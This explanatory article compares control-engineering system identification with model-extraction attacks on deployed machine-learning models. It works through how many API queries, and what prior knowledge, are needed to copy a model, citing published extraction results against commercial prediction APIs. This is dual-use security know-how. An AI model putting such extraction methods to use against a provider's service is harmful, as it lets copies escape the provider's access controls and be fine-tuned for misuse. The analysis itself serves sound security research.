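# System identification and model extraction: how many API queries it takes to copy a deployed model

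## Copying a model from its answers

System identification is the branch of control engineering that builds mathematical models of unknown systems from their inputs and outputs. In an example from *Nonlinear System Identification* (Schoukens and Ljung, 2019), a shaker applies a known force at the tip of an aircraft wing, sensors record the acceleration, and the engineer fits equations that predict the acceleration from the force. In *Perspectives on System Identification*, Ljung credits Lotfi Zadeh with coining the field's name in 1956.

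In model extraction, someone sends inputs to a model on another company's servers (the target), collects the answers, and uses them to build a second model (the copy) that behaves like the first. A query is one input and its answer. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues first showed this against commercial services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). They trained their own small classifier on Amazon's platform, then copied it through its prediction API with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The copy matched the target on every input they tried.

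A deployed model is one that its owner runs for other people to use. Users never receive the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. They send requests to the model and get replies through an API (application programming interface), a set of rules for communication between programs. Depending on the service, an image classifier may return only its most likely label, that label with a confidence score, or a score for every class.

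A language model returns text. In the example on OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, the caller asks gpt-6.2-astra for a one-sentence hello. The reply contains a seven-word greeting and a count of the tokens used, 19 in and 10 out. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Where the model supports it, the caller can also request log-probabilities, which show the likelihood the model assigned to each of up to 20 candidate tokens at every position. Callers pay by the token, so a copier's query budget may be set in tokens or in requests.

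### The parts of an identification problem

Schoukens and Ljung name four "lead actors" in any identification problem: the data, the set of candidate models, the estimation method and the validation. Each has a counterpart in model extraction if the data are split into inputs and outputs.

| Part | Identifying a physical system | Copying a deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Signals the engineer applies, such as a force | Images, table rows or prompts |
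| Outputs | Sensor readings, usually noisy | Labels, scores or text from the API |
| Candidate models | For example, all linear models with a given number of state variables | All networks with a given architecture, often starting from pretrained weights |
| Criterion of fit | Squared gap between measured and predicted outputs | A training loss for the gap between the copy's answers and the target's |
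| Check on fresh data | A recording that played no part in the fit | Held-out inputs on which the copier compares the two models |

θ usually stands for a candidate model's adjustable numbers, y(t) for the measured output at time t, and ŷ(t|θ) for the candidate's predicted output. Estimation means choosing the θ that minimises the sum of ‖y(t) − ŷ(t|θ)‖². A copier who trains a network on the target's scores also minimises the gap between the two models' outputs, but typically measures it with cross-entropy, which penalises the copy for giving low probability to classes that the target scored highly.

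The last row of the table matters because a flexible enough set of candidate models can fit almost any data. For simple curve fitting, Ljung gives the expected error on fresh data as roughly (1 + 2d/N) times the error on the data used for fitting, where d is the number of adjustable parameters and N is the number of observations. With 10 parameters and 100 observations, the expected error on fresh data is about 20% larger than the error on the fitted data.

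Copying a deployed model differs from identifying a physical system in two ways, both of which favour the copier. First, no equation describes a real wing perfectly, so control engineers treat the "true" system as a convenient fiction. A deployed network does have a true description, stored in a file on the provider's servers, and a copier who guesses the architecture correctly has a set of candidates that contains it. Second, a push on a physical system affects later readings, but a chat request of the kind OpenAI documents carries the whole conversation so far, so the copier can begin each query from a known state.

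### What counts as a copy

The number of queries needed to copy a model depends heavily on the copier's goal. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues ranked the possible goals by difficulty in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), and the ranking below adds one step to theirs.

The easiest goal is equal task performance, which means the copy gives the right answer as often as the target does, even if the two make different mistakes. A company that distils a rival's language model on an industrial scale may want no more than this. A copier with enough labelled data could reach this goal without any queries by training an equally good model from that data.

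Average fidelity is the probability that the copy's answer matches the target's, whether or not the target is correct, on an input drawn from a given distribution. The copier chooses the distribution and the measure of similarity that defines a match. Fidelity can vary widely with the distribution, so a fidelity figure means little unless the distribution is also reported. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier of clothing images using the target's own training images as queries. Fidelity was 93.4% on ordinary test images, 67.1% on images altered to fool the target, and 60.2% on random pixels.

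Uniform accuracy adds the requirement that the error be small on every input. (Tramèr and colleagues use "uniform error" for something weaker, the average disagreement over inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space.) A copy with high average fidelity may not meet this requirement. Even if it agrees with the target on 99.9% of inputs, it may be wildly wrong on the rest, and an attacker looking for the target's weak spots may care about exactly those inputs.

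Functional equivalence means that the copy gives the same output as the target on every input. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, cover this goal and the previous one with a single definition. Two models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ when x is drawn from S. Setting δ to zero gives uniform accuracy with tolerance ε. Setting ε to zero as well gives exact equivalence, which implies perfect fidelity under every input distribution. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses "functionally equivalent" more loosely, for a different model that performs similarly at the task. That is the first goal on this list, and it is far easier to achieve.

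The last goal is to recover the weights themselves, which for many networks no number of queries can achieve. In a network built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, doubling everything going into one unit and halving everything going out doesn't change the network's behaviour. Neither does reordering the units in a layer. As Jagielski and colleagues point out, outputs can at best identify the family of networks that behave identically. The same limit applies in control theory. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, note that the internal description of a linear system is generally not unique, so they set out to recover one valid description among many. A system is identifiable if perfect data would determine it apart from such harmless changes.

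### Equal accuracy, different answers

The first two goals are different because a copy can be as good as the target without being much like it. In the invented example below, two spam filters sort ten messages into spam (S) and legitimate mail (L).

| Message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | S | L | S | S | L | L | S | L | L | S |
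| Target | S | L | L | S | L | L | S | S | L | S |
| Copy | S | L | S | S | S | L | S | L | L | L |

The target is wrong on two of the ten messages, 3 and 8, and the copy is wrong on 5 and 10. Both are 80% accurate, but they disagree on four messages, so fidelity is only 60%. A copy that was wrong on messages 3 and 8 would have had the same accuracy and 100% fidelity.

The gap narrows as the models improve. If each is right on a fraction a of inputs, they must agree on at least 2a − 1 of them. That minimum is 60% here, but 94% for two filters that are each right 97% of the time. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reports a matching pattern from 180 attack configurations run against each of three image classifiers, whose accuracy ranged from about 92% to 97%. The copies reproduced the targets' correct answers much better than their errors, and more accurate targets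 allowed higher fidelity. So a high fidelity score against a very accurate target is weak evidence that the copy has picked up anything peculiar to that target, and agreement on the target's mistakes would be stronger evidence.

Both quantities are harder to measure for language models, because two replies can differ in wording but agree in substance. Researchers still measure them separately. Liu (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compares six extraction methods that use only the target's text output, and scores each copy on both its capability and its fidelity to the target.

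### Two kinds of bound

A claimed query count of N is either an upper bound, which means that some method succeeds with N queries, or a lower bound, which means that no method succeeds with fewer.

For logistic regression, a simple classifier, the upper and lower bounds on the number of queries are equal. Given an input x with d features, the model returns the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), where w is a list of d weights and β is a single number. Tramèr and colleagues observed that each answer gives a linear equation in w and β, because ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β. There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 random queries are almost always enough to solve for them, which makes d + 1 an upper bound. It is also a lower bound, because infinitely many classifiers fit the answers to only d queries, and no method can identify the target among them.

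The answer holds only if the copier knows that the target is a logistic regression and the API returns precise probabilities. When the API returned only labels, Tramèr and colleagues' attacks on some types of model needed up to 100 times as many queries, and the copies matched the target on more than 99% of the input space instead of all of it.

Tsiamis and colleagues give a general definition of sample complexity for control, based on a class of systems, an error ε and a failure probability δ. A method's sample complexity is the smallest number of samples after which its error reaches ε or more with probability at most δ, whichever system in the class is the real one. Without that last condition, a program that ignores the data and always prints the same model would count as identifying that one system with no samples. Every bound therefore applies to a class of possible targets, and the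 class represents what the copier knew beforehand.

Upper bounds on the number of queries are much easier to find than lower bounds. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) shows that any learning algorithm that generates its own queries can serve as an extraction attack with the same query count, so decades of results in learning theory also apply to extraction. Experiments give upper bounds too, at least for the models tested, but they can't give lower bounds, because a better attack might succeed where one failed. A provider who wants assurance that a model is hard to copy needs a lower bound, and those exist mostly for simple systems and for networks that theorists designed to be hard to extract.

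### Queries, coverage and prior knowledge

Do the query budget and input coverage determine how faithful a copy can be, or does prior knowledge matter as much? Input coverage is how much of the range of relevant inputs, and of the target's behaviour on them, the queries test. Prior knowledge is what the copier has before the first query: the architecture, a pretrained model, or data like the target's training data. The answer matters for security. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that anyone with a copy can study it offline, fine-tune it for harmful purposes and prepare further attacks, all outside the provider's access controls. A cap on queries protects against this only to the extent that making a good copy depends on queries.

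Sampling widely across the inputs matters most when little is known about the system. Schoukens and Ljung compare a linear system to a flat plane, which a few points determine completely, and a nonlinear system to a crumpled surface, where samples from one region give no information about the rest.

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler example to show how prior knowledge affects the number of queries needed. A classifier separates two classes by a straight line through the origin, and only the stretch from 20 to 80 on a scale of 0 to 100 matters for the task. Two points are enough to find the line. If the owner bends the line outside that stretch, a copier who knows which part matters still needs only two points. A copier who doesn't know has to learn the bends as well, which takes at least six points, or ten if there are more bends.

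In experiments on realistic classifiers, Shafran and colleagues found that access to data like the target's mattered more than the strategy for choosing queries. They compared an attack that starts with no data and uses 20 million queries with one that uses 3,000 suitable images, 5% of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs. If labelling the whole dataset by hand costs $2,400, the first attack saves money only when a query costs less than $0.00012, and the second when it costs less than $0.80. They measured task accuracy, the easiest goal on the list, and left high-fidelity attacks out of scope.

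Jagielski and colleagues also measured fidelity and found the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, a copier with 250 queries and a large stock of unlabelled images reached 88.8% fidelity, while one who trained only on the queried images needed 4,000 queries to reach 87.4%.

Oliynyk and colleagues copied CIFAR-10 classifiers without any real images, using at most 45,000 queries, about a hundredth of what comparable attacks had needed. Their attack still relied on a great deal of prior knowledge, because the query images came from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that had already learnt what frogs and lorries look like.

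## Which inputs reveal a whole linear system

The number of queries needed to copy a linear system perfectly follows from a theorem. When the outputs have no noise, a short recording can determine the system completely, as long as the inputs vary enough. Each time step in the recording supplies one input and one output, so it corresponds to one query.

### The hidden state

Control engineers write a linear system as two equations:

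x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + Du(t)

The input u(t) is a list of m numbers, and y(t) is the output at the same step. The state x(t) is a list of n numbers that the engineer usually can't measure, and it holds everything about past inputs that still affects future outputs. In a heated room, u might be the heater's power, x the temperatures of the air and walls, and y a thermometer reading. The matrices A, B, C and D stay fixed, and copying the system means finding them or something else that gives the same outputs.

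The simplest experiment starts from rest, with every state variable at zero, and applies a pulse, which is an input of 1 at the first step and 0 afterwards. The outputs are D, CB, CAB, CA²B and so on, because the pulse enters the state through B, A multiplies the state once per step, and C turns the state into an output. Engineers call this list the impulse response and its entries the Markov parameters. These values determine the response to any input from rest, since a linear system's response to a series of inputs is the sum of its responses to each one. A system with several inputs needs a separate pulse for each.

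A system with one state, a = 0.5, b = 2, c = 3 and D = 0 has an impulse response of 0, then 6, 3, 1.5, halving at every step. Changing b to 1 and c to 6 gives exactly the same response, because the state is half as large and c is twice as large. Experiments can therefore determine a and the product bc, which is 6, but never b and c separately.

The same holds for any number of states. For any invertible matrix S, replacing A, B and C with S⁻¹AS, S⁻¹B and CS describes the same state in different coordinates and leaves every output unchanged. This change of coordinates is the linear counterpart of rescaling a ReLU unit. Oymak and Ozay (2018) point out in *Non-asymptotic Identification of LTI Systems from a Single Trajectory* that A, B and C remain ambiguous even without noise, but the Markov parameters are identifiable.

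### From the impulse response to a model

The impulse response goes on for ever, so a finite number of readings can determine it only if the later entries follow from the earlier ones. The Hankel matrix makes that dependence visible. Each row is a past in which the pulse came a certain number of steps ago, and each column is a future moment at which someone reads the output. For the one-state example, the top corner of the table is:

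| | Output now | One step later | Two steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse one step ago | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Pulse two steps ago | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Pulse three steps ago | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Every row is half the row above it, so the table has rank 1, and one hidden number is enough to explain it. In general, past inputs can affect future outputs only through the n numbers in the state, so the rank is at most n.

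The table's rank equals the number of states, n, if the table has at least n rows and n columns and the system is both controllable and observable. Controllable means that inputs can steer the state to any value, and observable means that the outputs eventually reveal what the state was. For example, an impulse response of 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 gives the rows (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 5). The third row is the sum of the first two, so the rank is 2 and the system needs two states.

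B. L. Ho and Rudolf Kálmán published a method in 1966 for turning such a table into a model. Oymak and Ozay set it out step by step, and on the example it runs as follows:

1. Arrange the responses 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 in a Hankel matrix with the rows (6, 3, 1.5) and (3, 1.5, 0.75).
2. Drop the last column to get H⁻, with the rows (6, 3) and (3, 1.5). Drop the first column instead to get H⁺, with the rows (3, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.75). H⁺ contains the same responses one step later.
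3. Split H⁻ into a product OQ, where O has n columns and Q has n rows. A standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition, does this. Here O is the column (2.449, 1.225) and Q is a row of the same two numbers.
4. Read C from the top of O and B from the left of Q. Both are 2.449, the square root of 6.
5. Solve OAQ = H⁺ for A. Since H⁺ is half of H⁻, A is 0.5.

D is the first output after the pulse, so it needs no calculation. The result is a = 0.5 and b = c = 2.449, which is a third description of the same system, and the product bc is again 6.

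For a system with one input, one output and n states, a table of n rows and n + 1 columns is large enough, and filling it takes 2n responses. Reading D as well brings the total to 2n + 1 readings, or 21 for a system with ten states. This equals the number of unknowns, which in the one-state case are a, the product bc, and D. Logistic regression likewise took d + 1 queries for d + 1 unknowns.

This count assumes that the engineer knows an upper limit on n. Without one, no finite number of readings is enough. For example, the responses 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 halve each time, but a system with more states could produce those four numbers and then stop following that pattern.

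### Inputs that leave something out

Engineers can't always bring a system to rest and send a pulse. A factory, for example, may have to keep running, so the recording starts from an unknown state. What they learn then depends on the inputs they apply.

Suppose the input to the one-state system is 1 at every step, and the recording starts after the output has settled. Every reading is then 12, the sum of 6, 3, 1.5 and the rest of the impulse response. The recording reveals only this steady-state gain. A memoryless system that multiplies its input by 12 would produce the same recording, however many samples were taken. A copy built from these samples could therefore be wrong about every input that changes over time.

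Persistent excitation rules out inputs that vary too little to reveal the whole system. An input sequence is persistently exciting of order k if no fixed weighted sum of k consecutive inputs, with weights that are not all zero, is zero throughout the recording. Equivalently, the matrix whose columns are the overlapping k-step windows of the sequence has linearly independent rows. A nonzero constant input has order 1 only, because the difference between consecutive inputs is always zero.

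Adding a sine wave of a new frequency raises the order by two, so five sine waves plus a constant give order 11. Yang and Lee (2026), in *A note on input signal generators*, prove that a random sequence of T steps for a single input has order (T + 1)/2, rounded down, with probability 1. This is the highest order possible for that length, because a matrix can't have more independent rows than it has columns. For m inputs, order k requires at least (m + 1)k − 1 samples.

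### Willems' fundamental lemma

In 2005 Jan Willems and three co-authors proved how much excitation is enough to reveal a whole linear system. *Beyond Persistent Excitation* (van Waarde, 2021) gives a version for state-space models. If the input to a controllable and observable system with n states is persistently exciting of order n + L, then weighted sums of L-step windows of the recorded inputs and outputs produce every L-step input-output sequence the system can generate, and no others.

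This works because the state at the start of a window (n numbers) and the inputs during it (mL numbers) determine everything that happens in the window. The possible windows therefore form a space with n + mL dimensions, and the excitation condition ensures that the recorded windows span all of it.

The lemma turns the recording itself into a working copy. From rest, the inputs 2, 0, 2, 0 drive the one-state system to the outputs 0, 12, 6, 15. With L = 2, this recording contains three windows:

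| | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Second input | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| First output | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Second output | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Suppose a copier wants to know what output follows an output of 10 when the input is 1 at that step and 0 at the next. Adding −7/6 times window 1 to 5/3 times window 3 gives those inputs, a first output of 10 and a second output of 11. The copier gets this answer without working out a, b or c. The system's equations give the same answer, since half of 10 plus 6 times 1 is 11.

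De Persis and Tesi (2019), in *Formulas for Data-driven Control*, use the same idea to design controllers. In one example, they simulated an unstable chemical reactor with four states and two inputs, and applied 15 random values to each input. From the recorded inputs and states, they calculated a controller that stabilised the reactor, without first estimating A and B.

For a system with m inputs and n states, and windows of L steps, the lemma's condition requires a recording of length T ≥ (m + 1)(n + L) − 1. With one input, ten states and windows of 20 steps, that is 59 samples. Counting columns gives a lower minimum of 49 samples, because the possible windows have 10 + 20 = 30 dimensions and the recording must contain at least 30 windows to span them. The two minimums always differ by mn samples, which is ten here.

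Windows of 20 steps are longer than this system needs. L only has to exceed the lag, which is the number of consecutive outputs needed to work out the state. For a system with one output, the lag equals n, so windows of 11 steps are enough for ten states, and the two lengths fall to 41 and 31. The second length again equals the number of unknowns, which are the 21 numbers that a pulse from rest would reveal and the ten that describe the unknown starting state. A copier who can start every query from a known state doesn't need to determine those ten.

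An API also produces many short exchanges instead of one long recording. This is not a problem for linear systems, because *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets* (2020) proves the lemma for several recordings, even if their lengths differ.

### What the extra samples buy

The lemma requires 41 samples, even though 31 can be enough, because the longer input is guaranteed to work for every controllable system with n states and from every starting state.

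In the one-state example, the lemma requires an input of order 3, but the inputs 2, 0, 2, 0 have only order 2. They worked when the system started from rest, but they fail if the first output is 8. The outputs then alternate between 8 and 16, and a different one-state system, whose output is four times the current input plus eight times the previous one, produces the same readings.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
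|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Original system, from rest | 0 | 12 | 6 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Original system, first output 8 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Rival system | 8 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 0 |

A fifth input of 0 breaks the alternation, and the two systems now give different outputs, 8 and 0. It also raises the order of the input to 3. Five samples is the length the lemma's formula gives for n = 1 and L = 2.

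In *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma*, Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025) call an input universal if it yields sufficient data from every controllable system and every starting state. They prove that an input is universal if and only if it is persistently exciting of order n + L. The lemma had already shown that every such input is universal. To prove the converse, they take any input that is not persistently exciting of this order and construct a controllable system and a starting state for which the recorded windows fail to span the space. So if the engineer must fix the inputs in advance and wants certainty, the 41 samples are necessary.

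For systems with one input, they prove the stronger result that when an input falls short, almost every controllable system has some starting state from which it fails. This result doesn't establish how common those bad starting states are. Yang and Lee show that, for systems with one input and one output, they have measure zero as long as the input has order L or more and the recording is long enough. A starting state drawn at random from a continuous range would therefore miss them with probability 1. In the example, the only bad starting state for the inputs 2, 0, 2, 0 is the one that gives a first output of 8, from which the system already repeats with the same period as the input.

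An input of order below L, by contrast, fails from every starting state. For a system with n states, Yang and Lee's result cuts the recording from 4n + 1 samples to 3n + 1. With ten states, that means 31 samples instead of 41, and the input can be a constant plus five sine waves instead of ten. A copier who accepts a negligible chance of failure has little reason to use the longer input.

The equivalence between excitation and universality depends on the state being a finite list of numbers. Some systems have a state with infinitely many dimensions, such as a metal rod whose temperature differs at every point. *Data-Driven Control in Infinite-Dimensional Spaces* (2026) shows that an input to such a system must still be persistently exciting to be universal, but that persistent excitation is no longer sufficient. The input and the state can be related in a way that no condition on the input's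 derivatives detects.

### Choosing each input after the last output

An engineer who picks each input after seeing the previous output can be certain of identifying the whole system and still use the shorter recording. At every step, van Waarde's online method checks whether the latest window of inputs and outputs is a weighted sum of earlier windows. If it isn't, any next input will add information. Otherwise, the method avoids any next input that would make the new window redundant too, which for a system with one input means avoiding a single value.

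In the example above, after the inputs 2, 0, 2 and the outputs 8, 16, 8, any fourth input except 0 distinguishes the original system from its rival, so four samples are enough.

Each new window adds a dimension, so the method reaches n + mL dimensions in n + (m + 1)L − 1 samples, the fewest possible with windows of length L. This is the 49 found by counting columns. The engineer needs to know a window length greater than the lag, but not n, and stops when no further input could add a dimension.

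If the engineer can measure the state directly, the online method takes n + m samples for a system with n states and m inputs, while persistent excitation takes nm + n + m. The saving of nm samples is modest for one input but grows with the number of inputs. With ten states and five inputs, the online method takes 15 samples instead of 65.

The window length matters too, because an engineer who is unsure of the lag has to choose a longer window to be safe. *Beyond the fundamental lemma* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a recording to identify the system up to a change of coordinates, given limits on its lag and number of states. *The shortest experiment for linear system identification* (Camlibel, van Waarde and Rapisarda, 2024) uses those conditions to design a procedure that lengthens the windows as it goes and stops as early as possible.

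They give the example of a system with 80 inputs, ten outputs, 100 states and a lag of 20. The engineer knows only that it has at most 150 states and a lag of at most 100. Persistent excitation requires at least 20,330 samples, while their procedure needs 5,850. The engineer can't calculate the 5,850 in advance because it depends on the system's true size, which the engineer discovers during the experiment.

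The main benefit of watching the outputs is knowing when to stop, since random inputs would usually work just as well as inputs chosen in response to the outputs. Camlibel and colleagues note that random inputs give a sufficient recording of the minimum length with high probability, because each input only has to avoid a vanishingly small set of bad values.

An experiment of the minimum length can still fail if its inputs are carelessly chosen. In another of their examples, with two inputs and three states, 14 samples identified the system. When they changed the input in just one sample, the recorded windows spanned ten dimensions instead of the required 11, even though the input sequence still had the minimum order of excitation needed for any experiment to succeed.

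### What prior knowledge saves

All these counts assume that the target could be any system within certain size limits. In *Experiment Design for Set-membership Identification*, Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2026) ask how many samples an engineer needs if they know more about the target than its size limits. They assume that the engineer can measure the state and must choose all the inputs in advance.

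Suppose the engineer of a system with one input knows a range for every entry of A and B, for instance that one entry lies between 0.4 and 0.6. However narrow the ranges are, an input that works for every system within them must still be persistently exciting of order n + 1, the same order as without the ranges. If the ranges include even one system that isn't controllable, no input works for every system within them.

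Knowing the form of the equations helps far more. One example is a spacecraft flying close to another in orbit, with four state variables and two inputs. Persistent excitation would take at least 14 samples. Because the equations of orbital motion are known except for the orbital rate and the spacecraft's mass, six samples are enough, with a thrust at the first and last steps and none in between. Pilots prefer such inputs because the engines stay off most of the time, but without the equations, the recording might not identify the system.

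The largest reduction in samples comes from a network of 1,000 identical subsystems, each with three states and two inputs, for a total of 3,000 states and 2,000 inputs. A method based on persistent excitation needs at least 6,005,000 samples to identify it. An engineer who knows that the subsystems are identical and unconnected, and knows the form of their equations, has only five numbers to find. Shakouri and colleagues design an input that determines the network to within a set tolerance in 11 samples, even with a little noise.

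## How noise sets the number of samples

When the outputs contain noise, no finite recording determines a linear system exactly. An engineer can only ask how many samples bring the error below some ε, with at most a small probability δ of failure. Noise adds one term to each of the system's equations:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + Du(t) + z(t)

The process noise w(t) disturbs the state, so it also affects later outputs, as when someone opens a door in a heated room. The measurement noise z(t) affects only the reading at time t.

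The one-state system from the last section responds to a pulse with an output of 6 at the next step. If the sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 1, one reading is typically off by about 1. Averaging N readings with independent errors divides the typical error by √N, so the average of 100 readings is off by about 0.1 and the average of 10,000 by about 0.01. Each further decimal place of accuracy requires 100 times as many samples.

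### Large-sample formulas and finite-sample guarantees

Classical theory describes the error as the number of samples N grows without limit. Ljung (2013), in *System Identification Overview*, gives the covariance of the estimated parameters as

Cov θ̂ ≈ (λ/N) [E ψ(t)ψ(t)ᵀ]⁻¹

Here λ is the variance of the noise, E is an average over time, and ψ(t) lists how much the predicted output changes when each parameter changes. If a parameter hardly affects the predictions, its estimate has a large variance. The formula equals the Cramér–Rao bound, so for large N no unbiased estimator has a smaller variance.

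The number of samples needed also depends on the number of parameters. Hjalmarsson (2009) discusses a classical formula in which the variance of the estimated frequency response is proportional to the number of states. With a fixed limit on input power, a system of order 1,000 would take 1,000 times as long to identify as a first-order one.

Neither formula specifies how large N must be before it applies. Tsiamis and Pappas (2021), in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, add that large-sample results can hide the effect of the number of states inside an unstated constant. Finite-sample theory instead bounds the error at a given N. According to Ziemann, Tsiamis and colleagues (2023), in *A Tutorial on the Non-Asymptotic Theory of System Identification*, the bounds typically have this form:

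error ∝ noise × √((number of unknowns + log(1/δ)) / N)

A smaller failure probability is cheap. Cutting δ from 1% to 0.01% only doubles log(1/δ), from 4.6 to 9.2.

Such a bound holds only after a burn-in time, a minimum number of samples that is also roughly the number of unknowns plus log(1/δ). Ziemann and colleagues explain this minimum as the requirement that the samples be enough to identify the system if there were no noise, which links it to persistent excitation. The noise-free counts are therefore still a minimum, and noise adds to them.

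### A bound for a single recording

Oymak and Ozay prove a finite-sample bound for an engineer who sees only the inputs and outputs of one continuous recording. The engineer cuts the recording into overlapping windows of T steps. In each window, the last output is a weighted sum of the T latest inputs plus noise, and the weights are the first T entries of the impulse response. Least squares estimates these weights without any knowledge of A, B or C. With high probability, the error satisfies

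‖Ĝ − G‖ ≤ ((σ_z + σ_e + σ_w‖F‖) / σ_u) × √(N₀/N)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G, Ĝ | The true and estimated values of the first T entries of the impulse response |
| ‖Ĝ − G‖ | The largest output error that any T-step input can cause, if the squares of its values sum to 1 |
| N | The number of windows, in a recording of N + T − 1 steps |
| σ_u | The standard deviation of the inputs |
| σ_z, σ_w | The standard deviations of the measurement noise and the process noise |
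| ‖F‖ | How strongly past disturbances of the state reach the output, where F is the row 0, C, CA, …, CA^(T−2) |
| σ_e | An allowance for the unknown state at the start of each window |
| p, n, q | The numbers of inputs (m in the previous section), states and outputs |
| N₀ | T(p + n + q), times a constant and logarithmic factors |

The theorem assumes that the system is exactly linear, starts from rest and is stable. Stable means that the spectral radius of A, the largest magnitude of its eigenvalues, is below 1, so the effect of every input dies away. The inputs and both kinds of noise must be independent Gaussian random numbers, and N must be at least N₀. The engineer can choose Gaussian inputs but cannot control the noise.

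The error measure covers every input of limited size, including inputs unlike those in the recording. Because the target and the copy are both linear, a copy that is accurate enough on random inputs is uniformly accurate across all of them. This is not guaranteed for a nonlinear target.

The engineer has to choose T, and a longer window leaves out less of the impulse response but adds unknowns. For the one-state system with a = 0.5, the entries after the first ten sum to about 0.02, out of a total of 12. In general, T has to grow only with the time it takes for an input's effect to die out. With T chosen this way and no process noise, Oymak and Ozay's bound for the whole impulse response doesn't depend on the number of states. If the effect of an input dies out within ten steps, the bound requires no more samples for a system with 1,000 states than for a small system with the same memory.

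In simulations of random systems with five states, three inputs and two outputs, windows of 18 steps gave the smallest errors when there was no noise. With windows of six steps, errors rose less as the noise grew and fell faster when samples were few.

Noise also makes it harder to build a model from the impulse response. Suppose the responses 6, 3 and 1.5 are measured as 6.1, 2.9 and 1.6. The two-by-two Hankel matrix should have rank 1, but now has rank 2, with singular values of about 7.5 and 0.2. An engineer who treats the smaller value as noise recovers a one-state model, but would also lose a real second state with an equally weak effect. Oymak and Ozay prove that the Ho–Kalman method tolerates errors that are small compared with the smallest nonzero singular value of the true matrix, which typically corresponds to the system's weakest mode.

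Their bound on the resulting errors in B and C shrinks only as the square root of the error in the responses, so each extra decimal place of accuracy would require 10,000 times as many samples. *Non-asymptotic Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems Using Multiple Trajectories* (Zheng and Li, 2020) notes that a later refinement reduces this to the usual factor of 100.

### What accuracy costs, and what stronger inputs buy

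If measurement noise is the only noise, and constants and logarithms are ignored, the bound reduces to error ≈ (σ_z/σ_u)√(Tp/N). Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about Tp(σ_z/σ_u)²/ε² samples. The table uses Tp = 20, for example one input and 20 entries of the impulse response.

| Standard deviation of the inputs | Samples for error 0.1 | Samples for error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the noise | 2,000 | 200,000 |
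| Twice the noise | 500 | 50,000 |
| Ten times the noise | 20 | 2,000 |

Doubling the size of the inputs cuts the number of samples needed to a quarter. This stops helping at about 20 samples, since the engineer needs at least as many equations as unknowns. Physical limits may come sooner, because a wing may no longer respond linearly when a shaker pushes it ten times as hard. Someone copying a model gets a similar benefit from an API that returns precise scores, which are nearly noise-free, unlike randomly sampled text.

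The classical formula gives the same figures for a system with one output. With random inputs, each entry of the impulse response has variance σ_z²/(Nσ_u²), and the expected squared error is the sum of the 20 variances. The finite-sample guarantee is much looser. Its measurement-noise term, 8(σ_z/σ_u)√((Tp + q)/N), falls to 0.1 for one output only after about 134,000 samples. The scaling is thus a reasonable guide to how the required number of samples changes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee an error of 0.1 after 2,000 samples.

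### Why dependent samples need not ruin the rate

Consecutive samples from one recording aren't independent, because each state retains much of the previous one. A common solution is to cut the recording into blocks about as long as the mixing time, which is roughly how long a state keeps affecting later ones, and count each block as one sample. For a system with a = 0.99, the mixing time is about 1/(1 − a) = 100 steps, so 1,000 samples would count as ten.

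Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Without Mixing*, proved that this discount is unnecessary for linear systems. They studied x(t+1) = Ax(t) + w(t), in which only noise drives the system, the engineer measures the state, and least squares estimates A. Systems that forget slowly turn out to be easier to identify. For a single state, their results give the following errors, without constants and the dependence on δ:

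| a | How the error scales | Error after 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | √((1 − a)/N) | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | √((1 − a)/N) | 0.003 |
| 1 | 1/N | 0.001 |
| 1.01 (unstable) | 1/aᴺ | 0.00005 |

The noise at each step is independent of everything before it, even though the states aren't. A slow system also accumulates past noise, so its state moves further. The variance of the state settles at 1.3 times that of the noise when a = 0.5, and at 50 times when a = 0.99. The larger the state, the easier it is to distinguish its effect on the next state from the new noise. The noise level cancels out because stronger noise moves the state proportionally further.

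With n states, the error in the estimate of A depends on how far the noise moves the state in the direction where it moves least. The controllability Gramian, Γ = I + AAᵀ + A²(A²)ᵀ + …, measures this movement in every direction, and its smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, gives the value for the weakest direction. For a stable system and a long enough recording, the error is at most a constant times √(n log(n/δ) / (Nλ_min)).

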